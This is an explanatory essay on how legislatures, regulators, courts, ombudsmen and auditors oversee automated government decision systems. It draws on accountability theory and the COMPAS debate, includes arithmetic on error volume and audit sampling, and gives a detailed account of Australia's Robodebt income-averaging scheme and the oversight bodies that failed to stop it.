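# Democratic oversight of AI decision systems through legislatures, regulators, courts and auditors

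## How voters oversee decisions they never see

Governments and companies now use software to make many decisions, such as who receives a benefit, which tax returns an inspector opens, and which posts a website removes. An *automated decision system* is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people or transactions, whether it uses a short list of fixed rules or machine learning. The people affected can almost never inspect it. In a democracy they rely instead on institutions that answer to voters, chiefly parliaments and the regulators, courts, ombudsmen and audit offices that parliaments set up. *Indirect democratic oversight* is control of a system by these institutions, the *overseers*, rather than by voters themselves. The *operator* is the agency or company that runs the system and answers for its decisions.

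Political scientists and sociologists developed most of the theory of such oversight with civil servants in mind, before AI decision systems existed. Much of it applies well to these systems, but some of it rests on assumptions that no longer hold everywhere, such as that an official somewhere knows why a decision came out as it did.

### From a refusal letter up to the voter

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for housing benefit. Overnight, the agency's software compares her form with an address register, finds a second adult at her flat, adds an assumed income for him and refuses the claim. The register is out of date, because he moved out in March. Her letter gives the reason as "household income above limit" and does not mention the register.

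She rings the agency. The clerk can see the refusal and a reason code, but nothing about a second adult, and has no *human override*, the legal and practical power to replace a system's output with another decision. The clerk works under a head of agency, who approved the matching rule or signed a contract with the company that wrote it, and who reports to a minister. The minister answers to a parliament, which passed the benefit law and approves the agency's budget. The parliament answers every few years to the voters, including the woman.

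The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes this *chain of delegation* in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government. Voters delegate their sovereignty to representatives, representatives delegate most of their authority to a cabinet, and ministers pass much of theirs to civil servants or to more or less independent agencies. Officials then account for their actions to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters.

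Courts, ombudsmen and auditors are outside the chain of delegation. A judge delegated nothing to the benefit agency, but the agency must still answer to the judge. This matters to the woman because the long route through parliament is of little use to one person with one refusal. In an election she can only judge the government's whole record at once, not the address register on its own.

Software adds a link at the bottom of the chain, where people still make real choices. In the hypothetical agency, a contractor decided in an afternoon how old a register entry may be before the system ignores it. A generous cut-off catches more people who hide a partner's income, but it also refuses more people whose partner has left. Choosing the cut-off means deciding who should bear the consequences of mistakes, and parliaments exist to debate such questions. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation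 of Artificial Intelligence* generalises this point by defining an AI system in civic use as public policy put into a computational learning tool and placed inside a particular institution. It argues that democracies should examine the policy a system carries, and how it shifts resources and respect between people, before asking whether it breaches anybody's rights.

Finding the person who made a decision can be hard. Bovens discusses this as the "problem of many hands", an older idea in political ethics. So many people shape a policy before it takes effect that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, and an organisation's conduct becomes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He describes four ways around the problem. An overseer can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do, or make the minister answer for everyone, as parliaments usually do.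 It can also hold any member liable for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. The first two methods are practical for software because neither requires a judge or member of parliament to work out who wrote which line of code. They work less well on a supplier, which is outside the agency and has duties set by a contract.

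### Information, questioning, consequences

Politicians and commentators often use the word *accountability* loosely, and Bovens complains that it has become a dustbin for good intentions. He defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum (his word for whoever receives the account). The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

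In practice this involves three steps. The actor supplies information about what it did, the forum questions the information or the conduct, and the forum then passes judgement. The judgement may have consequences, such as a fine, a quashed decision, a resignation or an uncomfortable televised appearance. The definition requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen and audit offices can expose a failure and recommend a remedy but cannot enforce it, so they depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

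The definition excludes some practices that are often mistaken for accountability. An agency that publishes its source code on a website has been transparent, but it has not yet explained itself to anyone in particular, and no one is responsible for asking about the code. Public consultation is also excluded because it collects views before a policy is decided, while accountability concerns decisions already made.

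In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Madalina Busuioc (2020) examines where machine learning damages each of these three steps. She writes mainly about systems that advise a human official, which she considers the common arrangement in government. Her most detailed example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

Information about a decision system can be unavailable or impossible to understand for different reasons, which call for different remedies. One reason is secrecy. The company behind COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret, and American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets, so a public body can rely on a tool whose workings it may not disclose and perhaps has never seen. Another is the opacity of the model. A neural network learns its own features from the training data and passes them through many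 layers, and even its designers may be unable to say which parts of the input led to a given result. A third is size. When thousands of features each contribute a little, no judge or caseworker can follow how they combine, even if every weight is disclosed.

Only secrecy keeps the woman from understanding her refusal, since one sentence would explain the matching rule. Parliament can fix that by statute. It can't make a deep network understandable by law, but it can tell agencies not to buy one where liberty or subsistence is at stake, which is roughly what Busuioc recommends. She cites research in which simple models with two or three features predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. That is good evidence that governments don't always have to give up understanding to get accuracy, though it comes from one kind of prediction and may not carry over to tasks such as reading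 images or free text.

Opaque models also make decisions harder to question. A forum needs the reasons behind a decision before it can challenge them, and engineers have tried to supply reasons afterwards with a second, simpler program that imitates the first. Such an explanation is an approximation and may rest on different variables from the ones the original model used, so an official who reads it out to a committee could give a clear but wrong account in good faith. Busuioc also points to value choices hidden in a system's design. When journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, its developer defended the program by a different standard of fairness. Computer scientists then showed that one risk score cannot satisfy both standards at once. Somebody had to choose between them, but no legislature did so beforehand, and technical experts debated the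 choice when judges were already using the scores.

Consequences depend on the two earlier steps. People have trouble contesting a decision if they cannot learn its basis, and overseers have trouble ordering a repair if they cannot diagnose the fault. Busuioc gives the case of a Wisconsin defendant sentenced to six years in prison and five of extended supervision by a judge who referred to his COMPAS score. Neither the court nor the defendant had seen how the program produced the score, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this did not violate his right to due process. Busuioc also notes that many systems for deciding benefit eligibility keep no audit trail, which leaves little to examine even for an overseer with full powers. Human reviewers may be a weak safeguard if they tend to defer to the machine.

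Her article identifies places where accountability can fail but does not measure how often it does. Some of these failures depend on contracts and purchasing habits that governments could change. The COMPAS case also offers some reason for hope, because ProPublica's journalists started the dispute without ever obtaining the source code. They compared individual defendants' scores with what those people went on to do.

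### Police patrols and fire alarms

Accountability mostly works after the fact. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows that a forum can monitor an actor's conduct as it happens, and that officials may behave better because they expect questions later, but fact-finding and judgment come afterwards. So something has to start the process, and how soon it starts matters.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the standard account of this kind of oversight. Critics had argued that the United States Congress was neglecting its duty to supervise federal agencies, because committees seemed to inspect so little. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics were looking for the wrong activity. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, to find and deter violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it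 sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress itself. Legislators then look into the decisions that draw complaints.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to rely on complaints from citizens and interest groups ("fire alarms") rather than on their own routine inspections ("police patrols"). Legislators who patrol spend most of their time on sound decisions and still see only a fraction of the total. A complaint gives them a case that somebody cares about, and other people do most of the work of finding it. Infrequent committee hearings therefore don't prove that Congress has abandoned oversight.

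In *routine inspection*, an overseer initiates checks itself, through sampling, auditing or continuous monitoring. In *complaint-driven oversight*, checks begin when an affected person or group reports a problem.

*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) uses new data to argue that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* describes a proposal by the political scientist Elaine Kamarck, who finds that Congress still responds to scandals but has become less willing to monitor agencies routinely. Both findings can be true because Selin counts a wide range of actions, including some that serve as symbols or signals, and a legislature can take many of those without checking a sample of an agency's files.

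Relying on alarms to oversee automated decisions assumes, among other things, that the people who are supposed to raise them know when something has gone wrong. The woman with the refusal letter does not know. Her letter gives a plausible reason, she cannot see the register, and she has no way to learn that several hundred other people received the same letter that week. She may assume that she misread the rules. Busuioc, using McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, also warns that people who cannot understand a decision cannot sound the alarm, so the system continues without the correction their complaints would have brought.

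Alarms also need organisations to amplify them, and these are unevenly spread. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are on the whole less transparent than federal ones, with fewer watchdog groups following them and a shrinking press corps to report on them. States administer much of the country's welfare system, so some of the decisions that matter most to poor people are made by agencies that get less outside scrutiny than federal ones.

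Complaints are still necessary because they reveal unusual, specific harms that no inspector would have thought to look for. But patrolling, rather than waiting for complaints, can take less work than it did in 1984, when staff had to read paper records and hold hearings. An automated system can record every decision with its inputs, if the operator has had it built to do so, and an inspector with access to those records can draw a sample in minutes.

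### Weber's parliament and its right to ask

The difficulty is access, a problem the sociologist Max Weber described before there were computers. In the last year of the First World War, he published a long essay on why the German parliament, the Reichstag, was so weak. In *Political Writings*, Weber traces the power of officials to two kinds of knowledge. Technical knowledge comes from specialist training. Official information consists of the concrete facts of a case, which only officials can get because only they have the apparatus for collecting them. A member of parliament who knows an expert might make up for some of the technical gap, but no outsider can guess what is in the files.

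Weber thought officials protect this advantage by making official information secret. He considered official secrecy mainly a way to escape control, except in matters such as military technique and ongoing diplomacy. In a passage from his posthumous *Economy and Society*, which Harper's printed in translation in *Weber* (2009), he wrote that officials fight every attempt by a parliament to acquire its own expertise, because it suits them to face "a poorly informed and hence a powerless legislature". Weber was not a neutral observer. He wanted the Reichstag to become a school for national leaders and was furious at the officials who had run German politics during the war. But his argument does not depend on his anger, because parliament is equally ignorant whether an agency withholds its files out of caution, habit or embarrassment.

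Weber's remedy was the parliamentary right of inquiry (*Enquêterecht*), which the Reichstag did not have. A parliamentary committee should be able to summon the responsible officials, cross-examine experts and witnesses under oath, read the files and, where necessary, carry out on-site inspections. Parliament should use the right only occasionally, but its existence, as a "rod of chastisement", should make officials explain themselves without an inquiry. Because a governing majority would be reluctant to investigate its own ministers, Weber wanted a minority, of perhaps a hundred members, to be able to force an inquiry, take part in it, put questions and publish a dissenting report. He would also have let committees hear commercial and military secrets in confidence, so that secrecy would not prevent scrutiny.

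Germany later adopted much of this. The Bundestag's *Scrutiny of the government* lists committees of inquiry among the present German parliament's instruments, and Article 44 of the constitution requires the chamber to set one up when a quarter of its members demand it. German courts have also ruled that the executive must answer parliamentary questions properly. Taylor's 2020 note *Ways of Making You Talk* contrasts this with Australia, where the executive often gets away with withholding information that it legally owes to Parliament because enforcement is too weak.

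Weber's remedy assumes that some official in the administration has the knowledge a committee needs and can be questioned under oath. Automation can undermine that assumption. If the system is proprietary, the official may truthfully reply that the supplier knows and the agency does not, so the committee needs power over the company as well. If the model is opaque, the supplier's engineers may truthfully say that they know what it was trained to do and how often it has been right, but not why it refused a particular claim. Questioning them under oath won't produce an explanation that nobody has.

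### Does opacity make government illegitimate?

The philosopher John Danaher thinks this last situation threatens more than the efficiency of oversight. His 2016 paper *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so structure and limit what the human participants can do. He intends the word to be neutral, and it does not imply that computers have seized power. A tax office counts if its software picks out suspicious returns and recommends actions that staff then carry out.

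Danaher separates two complaints about AI decision systems. The first is hiddenness, the covert collection and use of personal data, which had already produced plenty of law and argument about privacy. The second is opacity, meaning that a system may work in ways that human reason cannot follow. Opacity bears on legitimacy, which coercive public decisions need if they are to have rightful authority over people. Danaher holds a mixed theory of legitimacy, in which good results count, and so does a procedure that people can understand and take part in. He finds either one alone unsatisfactory, since results alone might excuse cruel treatment of a witness, and procedure alone might excuse a fair-minded process that reliably ends in disaster.

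Danaher's argument is modelled on one that David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, presented as a threat for democrats to answer. If political decisions can have better and worse outcomes, and some people are better than others at finding the good ones, then it seems that those people should rule. Danaher applies this argument to algorithms instead of people. If algorithms find tax cheats or predict reoffending better than officials do, governments will have a respectable reason to hand over more and more of the work. With each step, people will understand less of how the state treats them and have less say in it, so the procedure will lose what made it acceptable even as outcomes improve. Danaher thinks refusing the technology would be morally undesirable because it would mean giving up those better outcomes. But he also doubts that people can keep up with it in any satisfactory way,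 and he ends somewhat pessimistic.

The main reply disputes the step from opacity to illegitimacy. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) accepts that opaque government can lose legitimacy, but only because opacity leads to breaches of the duties rulers owe the public and of the rights the public holds against them. An algorithm does not seem to be the kind of thing that has such duties. The standards that philosophers apply to human rulers therefore apply less readily to it, and anyone who thinks algocracy illegitimate has to find new grounds. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, responds to Danaher differently, weighing the threat against evidence on how much voters and policymakers know, and finds good reasons for governments to use algorithmic decision support nonetheless.

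The 2025 reply is persuasive about a world in which algorithms themselves govern, but less so about the housing-benefit letter. The agency that sent the letter and the minister both have duties to the woman, even though the matching software has none. Busuioc insists that administrators cannot outsource their duty to give reasons. As long as a chain of delegation connects the software to people who hold office, opacity can put someone in breach of a duty. Danaher's worry therefore still applies in a narrower form, because officials may have a duty that they no longer have the means to perform.

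In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* (2025), Sorota raises a more radical objection to the chain itself. He argues that representative democracy already rests on a "paradigm of deference", in which citizens state a preference every few years and leave the rest to officials and experts, and that AI fits too easily into that habit. He thinks better explanations would not help much, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". He wants citizens to deliberate and decide far more themselves, and points to Ireland's citizens' assemblies and to vTaiwan, a platform that uses machine learning to map where thousands of public comments agree. An assembly could debate whether a benefit agency should match claims against an address register, and might reach a better decision than the contractor did in an afternoon. But it could not review last week's refusals. Someone would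 still have to do that, and citizens who had made the rule themselves would have as much reason as anyone to want it done.

### What scale multiplies, and what it leaves alone

How much difference the speed of that checking makes is a matter of arithmetic. The number of wrong decisions before somebody halts a faulty system is

wrong decisions = volume × error rate × delay.

If a hypothetical automated system decides 10,000 claims a week, gets 5% of them wrong, and runs for two years (104 weeks) before overseers stop it, it makes 10,000 × 0.05 × 104 = 52,000 wrong decisions. An office of human clerks with the same error rate and the same delay, but deciding only 200 claims a week, would make 1,040.

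| | Automated system | Small office |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a week | 10,000 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions a week | 500 | 10 |
| Wrong after 104 weeks | 52,000 | 1,040 |
| Wrong if halted after 4 weeks | 2,000 | 40 |
| Files to sample (two years' decisions, within five points) | 385 | 378 |

The software makes no more errors per claim than the clerks did, but it decides so many more claims that it passes their two-year total of errors early in its third week. When offices were small, a legal system could tolerate the delay while a complaint went through an ombudsman and a committee. The same delay now allows fifty times as many wrong decisions. Of the three quantities in the formula, overseers have the most control over delay, and cutting it from two years to four weeks spares 50,000 people a wrong decision.

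The bottom row of the table holds the good news. To estimate an error rate by random sampling, an inspector needs a number of files given by

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

where e is the acceptable margin of error, z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence, and p is the true error rate. The inspector does not know p in advance and so uses one half, the value that demands the largest sample. For a margin of five percentage points this gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385. The size of the population does not appear in the formula. It matters only when the population is small enough for the sample to use up a noticeable part of it, which is why the small office gets away with seven files fewer. A million decisions are no harder to sample than twenty thousand.

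If the true error rate is 5%, the inspector should find about 19 wrong decisions among the 385. Because the margin of error narrows at low rates, this result would place the true rate at roughly 3% to 7%, easily high enough to justify a closer look. A small team could read the files in a few weeks, or faster with its own AI tools. As with ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the inspector does not have to understand the model, only to compare its outputs with what they should have been, so the check works as well on an opaque system as on a simple one.

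This check only works if the operator has kept records and the inspector can draw the sample, since an agency that picks the files can pick ones it decided correctly. Someone must know the benefit rules well enough to identify wrong refusals, and must check other sources when the register itself is wrong. A finding that 5% of refusals were wrong must also reach somebody with the power to stop the system. There is a *balance of power* between overseers and the operator when the overseers have enough access, analytic capacity and legal force to check the operator in this way.

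Random sampling can, however, miss errors that affect only a small group. Suppose the address register treats everyone in a certain type of shared housing as one household, so the software wrongly refuses all of them, and these people make up 0.1% of claims. An inspection that randomly samples 385 claims has about a 68% chance (0.999^385) of including none of them. Even a sample that included one would show a single wrong file among many. The whole group adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate, which in a year of 520,000 decisions means 520 people wrongly refused.

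Larger random samples are an inefficient solution. The inspector would need about 3,000 files for a 95% chance of seeing even one member of the group, and about 385,000 to estimate its error rate with the earlier precision. Because the group has only 520 people, sampling it directly would give the same precision with about 222 files. But the inspector can do this only if the records show who lives in shared housing and someone has already thought to check that category. Very often that person will be a tenant who has compared letters with the neighbours and called the agency to complain.

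## Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debts

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people whose reported earnings did not match tax records. Many of them owed less than the government demanded, or nothing, and the method of calculating the debts had no legal basis. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, so anyone could have checked the faulty step with a calculator. Nearly every kind of oversight body in Australia examined the scheme at some point, but it still ran for more than four years.

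### Dividing a year's pay by twenty-six

Australian law ties most working-age benefits to what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to Centrelink, the welfare office of what was then the Department of Human Services. Employers report to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole financial year. The department had compared the two sets of records long before Robodebt. When the records didn't match, a compliance officer examined the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

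The new scheme cut out most of that work. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview of how it operated from a later royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. The department sent each person a letter about the mismatch and asked for an explanation online. If the person did not give one, or the department did not accept it, the software divided the total the employer had reported evenly among the fortnights in the reported period, often the entire year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and recorded any excess payment as a debt.

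Suppose a man earns $26,000 in the first half of the financial year, at $2,000 a fortnight, and then loses his job. For the remaining 13 fortnights he draws a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above $150. He truthfully reports no income during that time. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and records him as earning $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those in which he had no work.

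| Each benefit fortnight | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = $425 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $2,275 |

The difference between the two totals, $5,525, becomes his debt. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to $6,077.50. The man, his employer and the tax office have all reported correctly. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits tend not to have such steady earnings.

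He now has to prove that he owes nothing, using payslips that might be five years old. When the scheme began, the department told recipients on its website to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The department left the compliance section's telephone number off its letters to make people respond online, and it wrote to former recipients at addresses they might have left years before. If the man logs on and confirms the $26,000 figure, which is correct, the software still averages it.

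Officials had good reason to expect this, because only about 40% of people made contact in trials in 2015. According to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by late January 2017, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### From twenty thousand a year to twenty thousand a week

Before automation, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. In September 2016 the department went from a limited release to about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. The commission noted that the old reviews had probably already recovered most of the money worth recovering. By automating, the department therefore extended its demands from the strongest cases to hundreds of thousands of weaker ones.

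In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from some 381,000 of them by docking later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives larger counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. Beach also noted many documented deaths connected to a debt claim. The latest settlement lets bereaved partners and relatives seek compensation if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

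In 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money it had collected through averaging and cancel the unpaid debts. It settled a class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start, and in 2021 the court approved a payment of about $112 million. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a much more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two class members sought to reopen the settlement, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved a new one of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation.

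The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion. The original budget package was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their category, or an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the process expects to begin paying assessed claims in mid-2028, so someone who received a false debt at the end of 2016 may wait more than eleven years for an assessed payment.

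### Lawyers who could only advise

Government officials were the first to spot the flaw, before the scheme existed. In late 2014 Human Services described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Social Services' in-house lawyers replied that the law required using actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. A policy team gave similar advice and added that debts calculated this way could be wrong.

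In February 2015 a briefing to ministers stated that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal position had reversed. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* describes a later anti-corruption investigation, which found that Morrison was not corrupt and blamed his failure to notice the misleading advice on shortcomings in the departments.

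The change in the paperwork also meant that parliament never considered a bill to authorise averaging. Such a bill would have had to change, retrospectively, the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the commission thought it would certainly have met opposition. Members of parliament would have seen the worked example above, or one like it. Instead they approved a budget containing a measure to improve the "integrity" of welfare payments. The lawyers had understood the problem early and correctly, but they had no power to stop the proposal or alert parliament.

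### Complaints that reached everyone

People caught by Robodebt soon knew that something was wrong, unlike the woman with the refusal letter. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of demonstrably false debts. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. In December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister for human services and identified averaging as a source of the errors. The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the start of 2017.

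The minister, Alan Tudge, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of his power. The system continued in modified forms and at greater volume. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and some 929,000 under the versions that followed, so roughly four-fifths of the reviews took place after the problem had been front-page news.

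The fire alarms had gone off, but the complaints went first to a minister who was defending the scheme and counting on its savings.

### Rulings that changed one debt at a time

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could re-examine a debt and set it aside. From 2017 some of its members set debts aside because an average income cannot by itself prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. This was the central legal flaw, and the tribunal members identified it more than two years before the scheme ended.

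The tribunal's order bound the department only in that case. The law required officials to take relevant tribunal decisions into account when applying policy, and they could appeal to the tribunal's upper tier if they disagreed. Human Services did neither; it carried out the order for that person and kept averaging everyone else's income. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted in evidence that she had never read a significant 2017 decision against the scheme.

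The department benefited from accepting its losses without appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that first-tier decisions were not published, whereas an appeal would have made the reasoning public. People with new debts therefore could not find out that others with the same complaint had already won, and journalists and senators could not count the department's losses. The department received every decision, so it had the fullest record of how often its method failed.

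In 2018 a tribunal member found averaging unlawful, relying on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal. The ruling led Social Services to ask an outside law firm for an opinion. The firm's draft, delivered in August 2018, said that the law did not permit averaging. Officials never had the draft finalised and never acted on it.

### An Ombudsman with half an answer

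The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates federal agencies and can begin an inquiry without a complaint. He opened one into Robodebt in early 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. The department left out the 2014 advice and sent a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who considered averaging acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case.

When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, Social Services handed over the 2014 document. It said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures, and that this removed the legal difficulty. That was untrue, because the plan had always included this opportunity. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that a deputy secretary at Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to.

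The Ombudsman's April 2017 report, prepared with a good deal of input from Human Services staff, criticised technical faults in the system but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information available. The Ombudsman reached this conclusion by examining the business rules. Comparing a few hundred averaged debts with people's payslips would have been a better test. Ministers and officials cited the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the royal commission's judgement that the investigation "did more harm than good".

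The Ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice before it published its report, so the deception does not explain all of this. Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, told the commission that he had still doubted the department's legal position, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). He said he should have referred the question to a tribunal. A draft of the report raised the legality of averaging, but the final version did not. The office could not order the department to stop, but it could have published its doubts. It raised them again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it to leave them out of a follow-up report in 2019.

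The omission also weakened the Senate committee that examined the scheme next. The committee made adverse findings but could not cancel debts, and the government answered it with the Ombudsman's report. A committee can summon officials and demand documents, although information may still be withheld from it in the way Taylor described. Carney adds that parliamentary committees lacked the expert submissions and the staff to find the fatal legal flaw themselves. So the senators knew that the scheme was hurting people, but not that the government had been told in 2014 that it might be illegal.

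### The case the department could not avoid

Unlike the other overseers, a court could declare the method unlawful, but only after somebody sued. Madeleine Masterton brought the first application for judicial review to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, the government's own solicitors advised Human Services that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated her debt to nil from other evidence, hoping this would end the case, although it could have defended averaging before a judge and obtained a ruling.

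The government also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser. He advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady fortnightly earnings. A second case, *Amato*, was already before the court, and the government had no credible defence left. On 19 November the responsible minister announced an end to debts based solely on averaging. The government settled *Amato* later that month and agreed to a court declaration that averaged data alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

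The government never defended averaging at a full court hearing. It abandoned the practice when it faced a credible prospect of one, after nearly five years in which written advice, tribunal decisions and public anger had failed to stop it. Carney contrasts this with a 1977 dispute over unemployment payments for school-leavers, in which the High Court gave an equivalent ruling within months. Australia has since built up legal aid commissions and a system of administrative review to make such challenges easier, but the challenge to Robodebt was still slow.

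### What the royal commission could compel

In August 2022 Australia's new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. As Weber might have expected, the inquiry began only after the governing majority had changed. Its powers were close to those he wanted for parliament. The commission issued 380 notices demanding information or documents, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Within a year it had assembled the history that the Ombudsman, the Senate and the court had each seen only in part.

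The royal commission had no power to punish anyone, so it referred individuals to other bodies in a sealed chapter. The anti-corruption commission eventually found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, but it did not send either case to prosecutors because it judged the admissible evidence insufficient, partly because key admissions made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. Anyone designing an inquiry faces this trade-off, since answers that witnesses are forced to give may be unusable in a prosecution. The documents had more effect in the civil courts, where they led to the second settlement.

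Two of the commission's recommendations deal directly with automated decision systems. In Recommendation 17.1, the commission said the government should "consider" legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review. Departments should state on their websites that they use automation, explain in plain language how it works, and make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. In Recommendation 17.2, the commission said the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. Nobody had carried out routine inspections of this kind on Robodebt.

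In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and promised a comprehensive legal framework. The two recommendations above asked it only to consider acting, so accepting them did not bind it to legislate. In September 2026, *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reported on a private member's bill to impose such rules. The government rejected Holmes's closing observation that freedom-of-information law should no longer exempt Cabinet documents, arguing that ministers need to speak frankly in private. That is a serious argument, but the exemption also covers proposals like the one from March 2015.

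The changes for the Ombudsman were more concrete. The commission had recommended that department heads and their staff have a statutory duty to use their best endeavours to help his investigations. It also wanted him to have the same kind of access to agency records as the Auditor-General. The government responded with a bill, described in iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*, that obliges public servants to assist, makes it an offence to withhold reasonable facilities and assistance, and lets investigators search an agency's systems remotely with their own log-in, unless this would create an unacceptable security risk.

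With that access, an investigator in 2017 could have looked for the 2014 advice without relying on Social Services to send it. The duty to assist would also have made a misleading reply riskier for whoever drafted it. But neither change would have required the Ombudsman to publish his doubts, and he did eventually have the crucial document. Recommendation 20.4, that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier welfare decisions, might have helped more, because a series of public rulings against averaging would have been very hard to leave out of a report on whether the scheme was lawful.

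### Officials or technology?

Many people who have studied Robodebt regard it as a failure by officials in which software played a minor part. Nataliya Ilyushina, in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blames people for misjudging what the machine could do. Carney thinks it is a stretch to call the scheme automated decision-making at all, because it mostly used an existing data match and removed the human investigation that used to follow.

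In the 2015 trials, which were a manual version of the scheme, staff raised debts from the same tax data when people failed to respond, so the method was unlawful before anyone automated it. After the online system failed in 2017, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries, but the income averaging continued. This put more humans in the process without giving them authority to reject its basic assumption. Officials had the legal advice and the tribunal rulings in plain English, so opaque technology does not explain the long delay in stopping the scheme.

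Besides carrying out a bad decision, the software added errors of its own. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission found the automation extremely rigid and unable to depart from its set actions. An officer who phoned the man in the example would have quickly learned that he had lost his job mid-year, but the projected savings depended on officers not making such calls.

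Scale is the strongest reason not to dismiss the technology's role. At 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed more than two decades to reach 433,000 people, even at one file each. In the earlier formula for accumulated errors, officials chose a method with a high error rate and prolonged the delay, while automation increased the volume. The claim is right about who was to blame, but if a government improved only its officials' conduct, the next honest mistake could still affect as many people just as quickly.

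The courts could end Robodebt because it was illegal. Carney doubts that, under the arrangements that existed at the time, a scheme with all its other features but a sound legal basis would have ended without a change of government. He has the same doubt about a scheme that used a sophisticated machine-learning model.

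## Australia's aged care assessment algorithm

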